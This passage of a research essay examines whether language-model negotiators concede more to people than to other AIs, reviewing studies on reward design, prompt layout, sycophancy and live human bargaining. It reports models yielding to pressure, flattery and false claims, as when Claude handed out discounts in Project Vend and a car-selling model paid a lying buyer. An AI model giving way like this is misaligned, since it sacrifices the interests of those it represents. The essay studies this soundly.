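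Bergemann and colleagues trace the reversal to their reward, which favoured closing because it gave no credit for the gain either when a model sensibly walked away or when it accepted a losing deal. That can't fully explain the smaller buyer's results. After imitation, it reached agreement in about 70% of the possible deals and won 41% of the gain in each, an average of 28% across all possible deals. After reinforcement learning, it would have averaged only 20% even if it had closed every possible deal. Reinforcement learning therefore lowered the payoff it was supposed to raise, even against the opponent used in training.

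Other parts of the reward may have contributed. Up to 1.5 of the 2.5 available points did not depend on the price. Some were for writing commands correctly, and others were for not accepting or proposing terms worse than ones already rejected. A model can easily avoid accepting or proposing worse terms later by accepting early. A model can therefore learn to concede from a reward that does not measure kindness or human approval, so a concession by a tuned model is not in itself a sign of RLHF.

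Model size and training settings matter too. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) took tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 in four sizes and trained them as sellers, rewarding each for its own payoff. The sellers negotiated contracts with seven to ten terms, and scored 0 for their worst possible contract, 1 for their best and −0.3 for failing to agree. With the same settings, the smallest model gained only 0.001 and the largest gained 0.078. Tripling the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, raised the second-smallest model's gain from 0.023 to 0.089. The study included only one training run for each combination of size and settings, so the exact figures may not be repeatable. Still, a weak result from a small model may just reflect poorly chosen settings.

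The trained sellers still made concessions. Before training, sellers named specific terms in their opening message in at most 26% of negotiations. The two largest models trained at the higher rate did so in 77% and nearly 100%. Their opening terms would have scored about 0.75 if buyers had accepted them, and the final deals scored about 0.13 less. These sellers conceded from a much better starting point, so counting concessions alone would make them look softer than they were. Tabacof and Joglekar chose these measures after seeing the results, and the measures can't show that the bolder openings caused the gains.

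All the buyers in that study were language models. The sellers were trained against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, and the final test used Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. One small seller, trained at ten times the usual learning rate, improved mainly against Terra, which is from the same family as the training buyers. It had apparently learned to exploit a particular kind of buyer, but the test included only one buyer per family, so the difference could be specific to Terra.

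Payoff training could create a human–AI gap in the same way. A model that learns to hold firm in thousands of negotiations with other models gets no such practice with people. If it can tell that its counterpart is a person, it may return to the more accommodating habits of its earlier training and concede more to people than to AIs, even though its training never rewarded that difference. Or the model may be just as firm with people as it is with AIs.

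None of these payoff-training studies measured the gap, so there is no evidence either way. Researchers could measure it with the same four offers as before, replacing the base model with the assistant and the tuned model with the trained negotiator. This would be easier than comparing a base model with an assistant, because the assistant and the negotiator both already follow instructions and use the same chat template.

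## The counterpart in the place of the user

The simplest way to make two models negotiate is to give each one its own earlier messages as assistant turns and its opponent's messages as user turns, as in the sample code of *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* But in assistant training, the user turns came from the person the model was supposed to help. The model may therefore respond to its opponent the way it learned to respond to people, even if the prompt says the opponent is an AI.

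Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum prompts avoid this problem because the responder never speaks. It can arise in any negotiation with several messages, and its effect on the human–AI gap depends on how the two cues combine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model normally offers 35% and that a habit learned for people adds 10 points. Either the user turn or the word "person" may be enough to trigger the whole habit, or each may add 10 points of its own:

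| Where the counterpart's words appear | Offer to a person | Offer to an AI | Human–AI gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the user turn | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| In the user turn, if one cue is enough | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| In the user turn, if the cues add up | 55 | 45 | 10 |

If one cue is enough, an experimenter who uses only the user turn will miss any gap the model has. If the effects of the cues add together, the experimenter will measure the gap correctly but overestimate how generous the model is to everyone.

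### One offer in three layouts

Suppose a model is selling a desk and the buyer offers $70. An experimenter can deliver that offer in at least three ways:

| Layout | What the selling model receives | How the layout might distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| User turn | The offer alone, as a message from the user | The model may treat the buyer as the person it is there to help |
| Transcript | One message containing the whole conversation, with each line marked Buyer or Seller, and a request for the seller's next line | The model may write a plausible script instead of bargaining |
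| Tool result | The model sends its messages through a function, which returns the buyer's offer | The model may treat the buyer's claims as data |

In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) had two models negotiate terms such as the rent on a flat. Each model had a private table showing what every outcome was worth to it, and wrote a private note before each message. The researchers presented the negotiation as a transcript so that neither model bargained directly with the "human" role. They were concerned that traits encouraged by RLHF, such as greater honesty, might be unwanted in a negotiation, and hoped the transcript would reduce such effects.

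They compared the two formats only for GPT-3.5 and only on how often the parties agreed. The agreement rate was 44% with transcripts and 49% when the opponent's messages came from the "human" role. With 25 runs per format, the minimum for each experiment, the difference would have a standard error of about 14 points, so it could easily be chance. They kept the transcript format because some providers' software didn't offer the three separate roles that the other format required.

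An agreement rate also doesn't show who conceded. GPT-3.5 played against a copy of itself, and both used the same format. When such copies divide a fixed amount and each plays both sides in turn, their average share is always half, however readily they concede. To detect a concession, an experimenter would have to give one copy the user-turn format and the other the transcript, then swap them. If the user-turn format makes a model concede more readily, the copy using it should end up with less than half.

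Even with the transcript, the prompt for each message began "Your negotiating partner is sitting across from you", which suggests a person. Other details of presentation also affected the negotiations. For example, showing GPT-4 the current round number raised its agreement rate by almost 50%.

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models solve mazes by exchanging partial maps. They warn that a model may become too agreeable if its partner appears as the user, and that presenting the conversation as a transcript instead departs from the back-and-forth messages the model was trained on. As a compromise, they put the partner's words in the user turn but labeled them as coming from "other agent", after a system prompt had explained that the user was only relaying messages. They checked the effects of changing the mazes and the grading but not this layout,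 so we don't know how much agreeableness it removed. The design would suit a study of whether models treat people and other AIs differently, because an experimenter could change "other agent" to "other person" and keep everything else the same.

Taking the counterpart out of the user turn doesn't guarantee that a model will bargain hard. In the car negotiations that Cosentino and colleagues ran, models often conceded without gaining anything in return, even though each model received the full dialogue inside a longer prompt that also contained the current offer and instructions for the turn. Every negotiation used this layout, so the results don't rule out that models would have conceded even more with the counterpart in the user turn.

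### What else changes with the layout

A model may be less competent when it reads the conversation as a transcript. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) tested three Qwen models on a multi-turn task that required them to call tools. The models scored about 6–8% higher when the history came as separate turns than when it was all in a single user turn. A seller that loses track of a transcript might concede out of confusion, which could cancel out any firmness gained by removing the user.

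The effect of a message's role also varies between models. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested which of two conflicting instructions a model would follow when the operator's instruction was either a real system message or labelled text in a user message. When the operator's instruction came first in tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed it 6% to 49% less often as a real system message than as labelled text, depending on the model and its settings. OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed an instruction that came last in about 88% of conflicts when it was a real developer message and in 54–63% when it was labelled text.

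These tests measure which instruction a model obeys, not what price it accepts, and in the tool tasks, changing the role also changed the message's distance from the tool definitions. They are still a reason not to assume that a new layout will affect every negotiator in the same way. The template controls that Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart ran on base and tuned models changed the format of the whole prompt, not the role that carried the counterpart's words, so they don't settle whether changing that role would affect all models alike.

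The user turn may not always suggest a person, either. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists observations and tool results among the things developers put in that turn. A model trained on many such records might associate the turn less closely with someone to be helped. Layout might then affect assistants trained mainly on conversations more than models trained heavily on tool use.

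### From approval to agreement

Sycophancy is the usual explanation for why a model would give way to whoever occupies the user turn. The main early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023). According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in RLHF-trained assistants from several model families and traced it partly to human preference data that favours agreeable answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites further evidence that some kinds of sycophancy grow stronger after RLHF, but notes that tests showing where models are sycophantic don't identify the cause.

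A slight bias among raters could produce a strong habit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. The reward model will then score agreement about 0.2 points higher. With β, the weight on staying close to the starting model, at 0.1, a model that exactly maximised the training objective would multiply its odds of agreeing by

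$$e^{0.2/0.1} \approx 7.4$$

A model that had agreed 20% of the time would now agree about 65% of the time.

This habit would cost a seller money only if it extended from opinions to prices, and from the user to an opponent in the user's place. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested something close to the second step in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, using factual questions. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, then added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The claim came from the user, a neutral third party or a more credible source, such as an expert.

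The models adopted an unsupported claim more often from the user than from the neutral third party, so the user has some special influence. But credible sources swayed them far more often. When the user and such a source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer were more likely to side with the source. The models were especially likely to accept what a lookup tool returned, although most gave nearly as much weight to a user who reported the tool's result.

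Moving a buyer's messages from the user turn to a tool result might therefore make a seller less eager to please the buyer but more likely to believe what the buyer says. If the buyer falsely says that similar desks sell for $50, the seller might give the claim more weight because a tool returned it.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also varied who would see the answer. They told the model either that the user would see it and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions, which is hard to explain if the model agrees in order to gain the user's approval. However, both prompts said that the score depended only on factual correctness, which may have suppressed any tendency to seek approval. Training could also have left a habit of agreement that no longer depends on who will see the answer.

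The researchers argue that models yield to a user's claim mainly because they rely too heavily on new information, whoever supplies it. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. In two smaller open models, setting 1,000 weights linked to sycophancy to zero also made the models less likely to accept correct information from credible sources.

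If this is right, a tuned negotiator might yield to a false claim about market prices to a similar degree whether a person or an AI makes it. But a price is not a fact that the model can look up, and Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found no consistent sign that excessive praise or validation of users' opinions depends on the same mechanism. Giving way on price could also depend on a different mechanism.

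A model can also sound sycophantic without giving in. *MT-PingEval* (2026) had pairs of models collaborate on tasks in which each held private information. In the chess task, the Gemini 2.5 models did not wrongly accept their partner's early proposals, but Gemini 2.5 Pro apologised in about a fifth of the longer conversations. In one, it apologised for a statement and then repeated it. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), which studied spoken conversations with people, the model was highly sycophantic but argued for its own positions when it disagreed. Its sycophancy affected how people experienced the conversation, but not whether they changed their minds.

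### Sycophancy as a cause of early concessions

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (August 2026), Albayaydh and Zhao offer sycophancy as a possible cause of premature concessions. They suggest that a model trained to be agreeable is inclined to concede early or accept its opponent's framing, whether or not this is good strategy. They state that their experiments do not test this idea.

The experiments could hardly have detected it. In the main task, two copies of a model divided 100 units each of goods A and B. One side earned 2 points for each unit of A and 1 for each unit of B, and the other side the reverse. If each side takes all of the good it values more, their combined score is 400 points, the maximum. An even split of both goods gives 300, or 75% of the maximum. In free-form negotiations that ended in a deal, the two Llama models that Albayaydh and Zhao tested averaged 75% and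 76% of the maximum.

Albayaydh and Zhao describe a tendency to settle for splits that sound fair. But their measure of joint gains gives an even split and a total capitulation the same score of 300 points, because if one side had surrendered everything, the other would have earned 100 from A and 200 from B. They report how often the parties agreed and the size and variation of the joint gains, but not how far each side moved from its opening position.

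Some of the other errors had nothing to do with pleasing a counterpart. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner paid the second-highest bid, each bidder's best strategy was to bid exactly what the item was worth to it. Llama 4 Scout did so in all 30 trials, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one. The bidders received no messages from opponents, so they had nothing to agree with. In one free-form negotiation, a model proposed a split and accepted it in the same message, which looks like confusion. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that a study of sycophantic concession has to exclude mistakes like these.

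### Telling sycophancy from strategy

An obvious test is whether a model gives way when the other side merely repeats itself. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in conversation, has a rule for reversals towards the user "after pressure without new reasons". In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), one copy of a Qwen3 model challenges another copy's position for ten rounds. A bargaining version could have a scripted buyer offer $65 for the desk ten times.

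Repetition can carry information in a negotiation, however, because a buyer who won't move may have little more to spend. A strategic seller would update its beliefs as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{firm}\mid\text{repeats})}{P(\text{flexible}\mid\text{repeats})} = \frac{P(\text{firm})}{P(\text{flexible})} \times \frac{P(\text{repeats}\mid\text{firm})}{P(\text{repeats}\mid\text{flexible})}$$

Suppose 20% of buyers are firm and always repeat their offer, while flexible buyers repeat theirs half the time. Each repetition doubles the odds that the buyer is firm, so the seller's estimate of that probability rises from 20% to 33% after one repetition and 50% after two. A seller that lowers its price at that point may be reasoning well.

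The experimenter can remove this information by telling the model that every buyer in the study repeats the first offer three times, whatever they can afford. The last fraction in the formula is then 1, and the repetitions give a strategic seller no reason to lower its price. If the model accepts that rule but still lowers its price each time, sycophancy becomes a much better explanation.

Researchers would also need a way to grade partial concessions. *SPINE* (2026) scores how firmly a model holds a factual position, from 4 if it explicitly rejects the user's claim to 0 if it asserts the claim as its own. A reply that keeps the general position but makes a soft or conditional concession scores 2. In haggling, offering $5 off to a buyer who collects today may be a good trade, so a middling score should not count as sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) likewise does not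 count politeness or warmth as sycophancy unless they compromise the model's independent judgement. In a negotiation, the equivalent harm would be losing the principal's money.

A model's reservation price provides a clearer test. If a seller's limit is $60 and it gets $0 without a sale, selling for $55 loses $5, which no forecast of the buyer's behaviour can justify in a one-off sale. The seller could still have misread its limit, so the experimenter should also offer $55 without any pressure. A model that misreads its limit should accept the offer about equally often with and without pressure, whereas a sycophantic model should accept it more often after the buyer insists.

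Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues recorded something similar by asking models to write down, before each message, which terms they would accept. When models played against copies of themselves, between 9% and 21% of each model's offers were worse for it than the terms it had just written down. These models worked from transcripts, so the result suggests that models can undercut their own positions without an opponent in the user turn. But the notes were not binding limits, and a model might have revised its terms between the note and the offer.

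In *Negotiating with LLMS* (2023), people sometimes got a model to accept less than its minimum price by lying to it. The model was selling a car and had orders to negotiate hard. It made only small concessions even when people asked for large ones. Inventing defects worked better, as did falsely claiming that the car was for use in a country where it would be worthless.

That pattern looks more like credulity than eagerness to please. But buyers also succeeded by falsely accusing the model of making mistakes, and it tended to agree. In an extreme case, it kept the car and gave the buyer a large sum of money. Such an accusation isn't evidence of the car's value, so sycophancy is a more natural explanation here. An experimenter could test this by having a scripted buyer make the same accusation both in the user turn and in a transcript. If the model gives in to please the user, it should do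 so less often in the transcript.

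## Bargaining with real people

A prompt can label a model's counterpart a "person" without anyone having to reply to the model's offers. Real people make low offers, plead, bluff and walk away. A model that offers more when the prompt says "person" may not concede more to someone who haggles, and testing this requires live negotiations with people.

Live play is harder to interpret, though, because people also treat machines differently. Suppose a model asks $100 for a desk and counters every offer with the midpoint between that offer and its own price. A person who opens at $60 gets a counteroffer of $80, while another model that opens at $70 gets $85. The seller appears to concede $5 more to people, although it follows the same rule with everyone.

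### People and models in separate groups

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models by having each play only among themselves. In the human games, 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. If one player valued blue chips at $0.20 and another at $0.90, both could gain from a trade. Each group made nine proposals per game, and participants received their gain from one of two games in cash. Groups of GPT-4o agents and groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents then played from the same starting positions.

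In the games with three colours, people captured 59% of the largest possible joint gain, and models captured up to 62%. GPT-4o made cautious proposals that left the other models a substantial gain, and those models usually accepted. People proposed trades that looked fairer but were refused more often.

No person in this study bargained with a model, so it can't show how models treat people. It does show that GPT-4o concedes a lot when no human is involved, as the car sellers did in the experiment by Cosentino and colleagues. The similar totals don't reveal this, because joint gain doesn't measure who conceded.

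### People against an unlabelled model

*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of economic games played partly in words. Its human data come from 3,405 people, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who played against Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The games involved dividing money, haggling over prices and persuasion. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart used these data to compare how well base and tuned models predict people's behavior.

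The sample screens call the other player Bob or Alice and don't mention a model. The sample prompts for models also refer to "two players" and give the other one a first name. According to Shapira and colleagues, the player's name was the only difference between a human player and a model. Gemini therefore had little to react to except the person's behavior.

They used a regression to compare what people and 13 models earned in each role, adjusting for the rules of the game and the opponent. The figures below are relative to Gemini 1.5 Flash in the same role:

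| Role | People | Range of the other 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing money, opening offer | +6.6 | −6.9 to +1.4 |
| Dividing money, second player | −17.1 | −1.5 to +2.6 |
| Price haggling, seller | −26.6 | +2.1 to +4.0 |
| Price haggling, buyer | −14.5 | +2.9 to +5.3 |
| Persuasion, seller | +20.5 | −0.1 to +6.3 |
| Persuasion, buyer | +54.8 | +9.7 to +28.3 |

In price haggling, people earned much less against Gemini than models did in the same role, whether they were buying or selling. They should have earned more if Gemini gave way to how people bargain. When dividing money, people did better than the models only if they made the opening offer. Human sellers also persuaded Gemini to buy more often than model sellers persuaded their buyers. This could be because Gemini too readily believed claims about a product's quality, which is different from giving way on price.

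The poor human results don't prove that Gemini bargained hard. The researchers paid $2,245 in total, averaging about 66 cents per participant, and some people may have played carelessly even though they passed two attention checks. A low average can also come from failed deals, not just bad prices.

A second result bears more directly on concession. When a model opened and a person replied, the model's opening offer and final payoff had a correlation of 0.63. When a person opened against Gemini, the correlation was only 0.18, so people who demanded more did not reliably get more. Shapira and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. They think it affects people more than models. Quick acceptance would also produce a high correlation, because a player whose first offer is accepted gets exactly what it asked for.

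### People who know that they face an AI

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) told participants whether their opponent was a person or an AI. In March 2026, 78 people at the University of Osaka each played ten rounds. A third of them played one another, and the rest played GPT-5.4. In each round, the two players had 100 points to divide. The first player made an offer, the second could refuse it and make a counteroffer, and the first could refuse that and make a final offer. Each refusal cut the value of the first player's points by 40% and the second player's by 60%.

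We can work out what two selfish players would do by starting from the final stage. There the first player can demand all 100 points, which by then are worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36 to that player. To avoid reaching that stage, the second player's counteroffer has to give the first player 60 points, which are also worth 36 at the earlier stage. The second player keeps 40 points, worth 16 to that player. A selfish first player should therefore open by offering about 16.

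People's opening offers averaged 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. They proposed an even split in 27 of 130 openings to people, but in only 9 of 130 to the model. They accepted offers below 50 at about the same rate from both, taking 85% of those from people and 86% of those from the model.

Half of the participants who played the model did so under a different payment rule, which gave them a 50% chance of being paid according to what an AI agent had earned against somebody else. Nearly all of them said afterwards that they had understood that the points they gave the AI might go to another participant. Their opening offers averaged 38.3, almost the same as under the other rule. But they accepted 98% of the model's offers below 50, apparently because a refusal might now cost a person money. A model that seems to get good terms from people may therefore get them because people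 think its earnings affect another person.

Even small differences in what people offer can distort a comparison of how a model treats them. GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of people's opening offers. In a follow-up, Fu and colleagues gave it every possible offer from 0 to 100, a hundred times each:

| Offer to GPT-5.4 | Accepted |
|---|---|
| 24 | 30% |
| 30 | 62% |
| 34 | 84% |
| 38 | 98% |

GPT-5.4 accepted almost every offer of 39 points or more. Since it nearly always opens by offering 40, it would probably refuse a copy of itself very rarely. An experimenter who compared the refusal rates would find GPT-5.4 harder on people than on AIs, even though the whole difference could come from the offers it received.

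### What GPT-5.4 offered people

GPT-5.4 was told that it was playing "a human user" and should try to earn as many points as possible. It opened at 40 in 253 of 260 rounds, far above the selfish benchmark of 16 but close to what people offer one another. People refused about 14% of its openings under the ordinary payment rule, so an offer of 16 would presumably have failed often, and opening at 40 may simply have been sensible caution.

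The model's own explanations are consistent with this, though they come from a separate set of 260 openings in which the researchers also asked for reasons. They mostly concern the cost of delay and the need to make acceptance attractive, and rarely fairness. Asking for reasons may have affected the choice, because in this set the model opened at 40 only 75% of the time and at 16 in 10% of cases.

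GPT-5.4 also refused some good offers. It turned down 38% of offers of 30 points, although its usual counteroffer could earn it only 16. In the live games, all but one of the 41 offers it refused were worth more than its counteroffer could earn. An agent that simply gave way to people would have accepted those offers.

On average, the model's counteroffers gave the person 58 or 59 points, whereas people who refused an offer proposed to give their opponent 27 points if it was a person and 19 if it was the model. Fu and colleagues describe the model's counteroffers as more generous, but its most common one, 60 points, is exactly what a selfish player should propose at that stage. Offering the model only 19 points was a risk that this calculation does not support.

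Fu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026) in which people acting as retailers bargained with model suppliers over wholesale prices and quantities. The outcomes mostly resembled those of bargaining between people. When the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, the models obtained higher prices, the opposite of what soft bargaining would produce.

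These results still don't show whether models bargain differently with humans than with AIs. The Osaka prompt always described the opponent as human, so GPT-5.4 may offer 40 points to any opponent.

### Talking to the model before playing

Unlike the Osaka game, in which people could send only numbers, *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) let participants talk. The study had 234 participants at two British universities play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2, and told each participant whether the partner was an AI or a person. In each round a player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other nothing. After every round there was an 80% chance of another.

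| Against GPT-5.2 | Participants | Rounds in which the person cooperated | Games in which cooperation broke down | Breakdowns that the person started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | 54 | 49% | 64% | 99.6% |
| Chat before each game | 72 | 84% | 27% | 81.5% |
| Chat before every round | 54 | 85% | 32% | 95% |

GPT-5.2 almost always cooperated in the first round, and people were usually the first to defect. This doesn't show that the model is the nicer partner, because a selfish player could behave the same way. A game lasts five rounds on average, so two players who always cooperate expect 150 points each. A player who always defects, against a partner that never cooperates again after a defection, expects 37 points in the first round and 17 in each of about four more, or 105 in total. A selfish player therefore earns more by cooperating, as long as the partner is likely to retaliate.

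The model's response to a person's defection is more informative about how soft it is. Without chat, it nearly always retaliated, for 2.4 rounds on average. With chat before every round, it often threatened to retaliate, but players carried out only 54 of the 108 threats that could be checked.

Anwar and Georgalos's detailed counts show that the model made nearly all the threats, although the paper presents the broken threats as a finding about participants. In the condition with chat before every round, about 544 of the 558 threatening messages came from GPT-5.2 and about 14 from people. At least 94 of the 108 threats that could be checked were therefore the model's. Even if people carried out none of theirs, the model carried out at most 57% of its own.

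When a person breaks an agreement after GPT-5.2 has announced a punishment, the model fails to carry it out about half the time, which may be the clearest sign of softness in the live experiments. But the two players talk again before the model acts, and the person may apologise or propose a fresh start. Forgiving them can then be good strategy, since mutual cooperation is worth 13 points more per round than mutual defection. To test whether the model is more lenient with people, the experimenters would need to have another AI defect and make the same apology, but none of their conditions paired the model with an AI.

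People also behaved differently here with the model than with one another, in a way that the Osaka results would not predict. In a further group, 54 people played one another, with chat before every round. They cooperated about 8 percentage points less than people who played GPT-5.2, although the gap was no longer clear in the last three games. Their messages had a median length of two words, and they reasoned about payoffs in 5.5% of them, compared with 14% of the messages people wrote to GPT-5.2.

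Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies best fitted people's choices. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, was the most common strategy against another person, at 40%. Against the model, unconditional cooperation was the most common, also at 40%, and tit-for-tat disappeared. These estimates are rough because the two strategies look identical until someone defects, and only 16% of rounds against the model followed a defection. The two groups also attended different universities and had chat windows of different lengths.

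People offered an AI less than they offered a person in one game, but cooperated with it at least as much in another. Researchers can't apply one standard correction for how people treat machines, because even its direction depends on the game.

### A shop that gave discounts

*Project Vend* (2025), a report by Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave way to customers while running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Employees messaged it on Slack, the office chat service, and talked it into providing discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and sometimes giving goods away. One employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claude announced that it would drop the discounts, but was offering them again within days.

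Anthropic speculated that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant such requests. This is close to the claim that human-feedback training makes models soft on people, and it comes from the company that did the training. But it is a guess about the cause, because the shop was not tested with AI customers asking for the same discounts or with a version of Claude from before assistant training. The customers were also Anthropic employees who had fun testing the shop's limits, which ordinary shoppers might not do.

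Claude lost some money because it priced certain items below cost without researching what they were worth, not because it gave way to customers. Since all the shop's customers were people, its losses may partly reflect being bad at business in general rather than a tendency to give way to people in particular.

### Replaying what people wrote

To isolate the model's side, an experimenter can hold the human conduct fixed. Let *c(L, h)* be the amount a model concedes when its prompt carries the counterpart label *L* and the conversation so far is *h*. Write H for a person and A for an AI. The difference between live play with people and live play with AIs is then

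$$c(H,h_H)-c(A,h_A)=\big[c(H,h_H)-c(A,h_H)\big]+\big[c(A,h_H)-c(A,h_A)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the label when the human-written conversation stays the same. The second is the effect of what the other side said and offered. For the desk seller at the start of this section, the first is zero and the second is the full $5.

Live experiments measure only the left-hand side, and the ones above measure only its first term. To measure the first bracket, an experimenter would save the messages people wrote in live bargaining and cut each conversation off where the model has to reply. Copies of the model would then receive the same conversation, half with a prompt that calls the counterpart a person and half with one that calls it an AI. Any consistent difference between their replies would come from the label.

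Fu and colleagues have already collected half of the data for a simple version, the hundred answers to each possible offer from "a human user". Running the same offers again from "another AI model" would show whether GPT-5.4 accepts less from people. It would be better to write "a human player" and "an AI player" in the two prompts, because the word "user" may make the model act like an assistant as well as telling it that the other player is a person.

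Pairing the replies also makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's offers vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 12 points, but the differences from switching the label within a conversation have a standard deviation of only 4. With 100 conversations per label, the standard error is 1.7 points when comparing two unrelated sets of conversations and 0.4 points when comparing the two replies to each conversation.

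If a person labelled "AI" writes "my wife will kill me if I pay that", the model may ignore the label or suspect a trick. The experimenter could ask a separate copy of the model to judge whether each writer is a person or an AI, and check whether the result holds in conversations that don't reveal the writer is human. Limiting offers to numbers avoids the problem, but it also removes the pleading and flattery that might set off sycophancy.

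The model's own earlier messages can also distort the comparison. In a recorded conversation with a person, the model may have conceded a good deal because it knew its counterpart was human. A copy that reads those messages with the counterpart labeled "AI" may stay as accommodating, making the label seem to matter less than it does. Replaying only the first human message removes this influence, but a habit of giving way under repeated pressure would not show up that early.

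A replay also ends after one reply. If the copy told that it faces a person offers $75 and the other offers $80, nobody knows how the original buyer would have responded to either offer. To learn how the label affects the final price, the experimenter has to return to live negotiations and randomise what the model is told. Every participant would know that they were bargaining with an AI, but not whether its prompt described them as a person or as an AI. People would then approach both versions in the same way, so any later difference in their behaviour would be a response to what the model did.

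Replay would also work well for comparing a base model with its tuned versions, because a base model can continue a written conversation more easily than it can hold a live one, and every checkpoint would face the same people.
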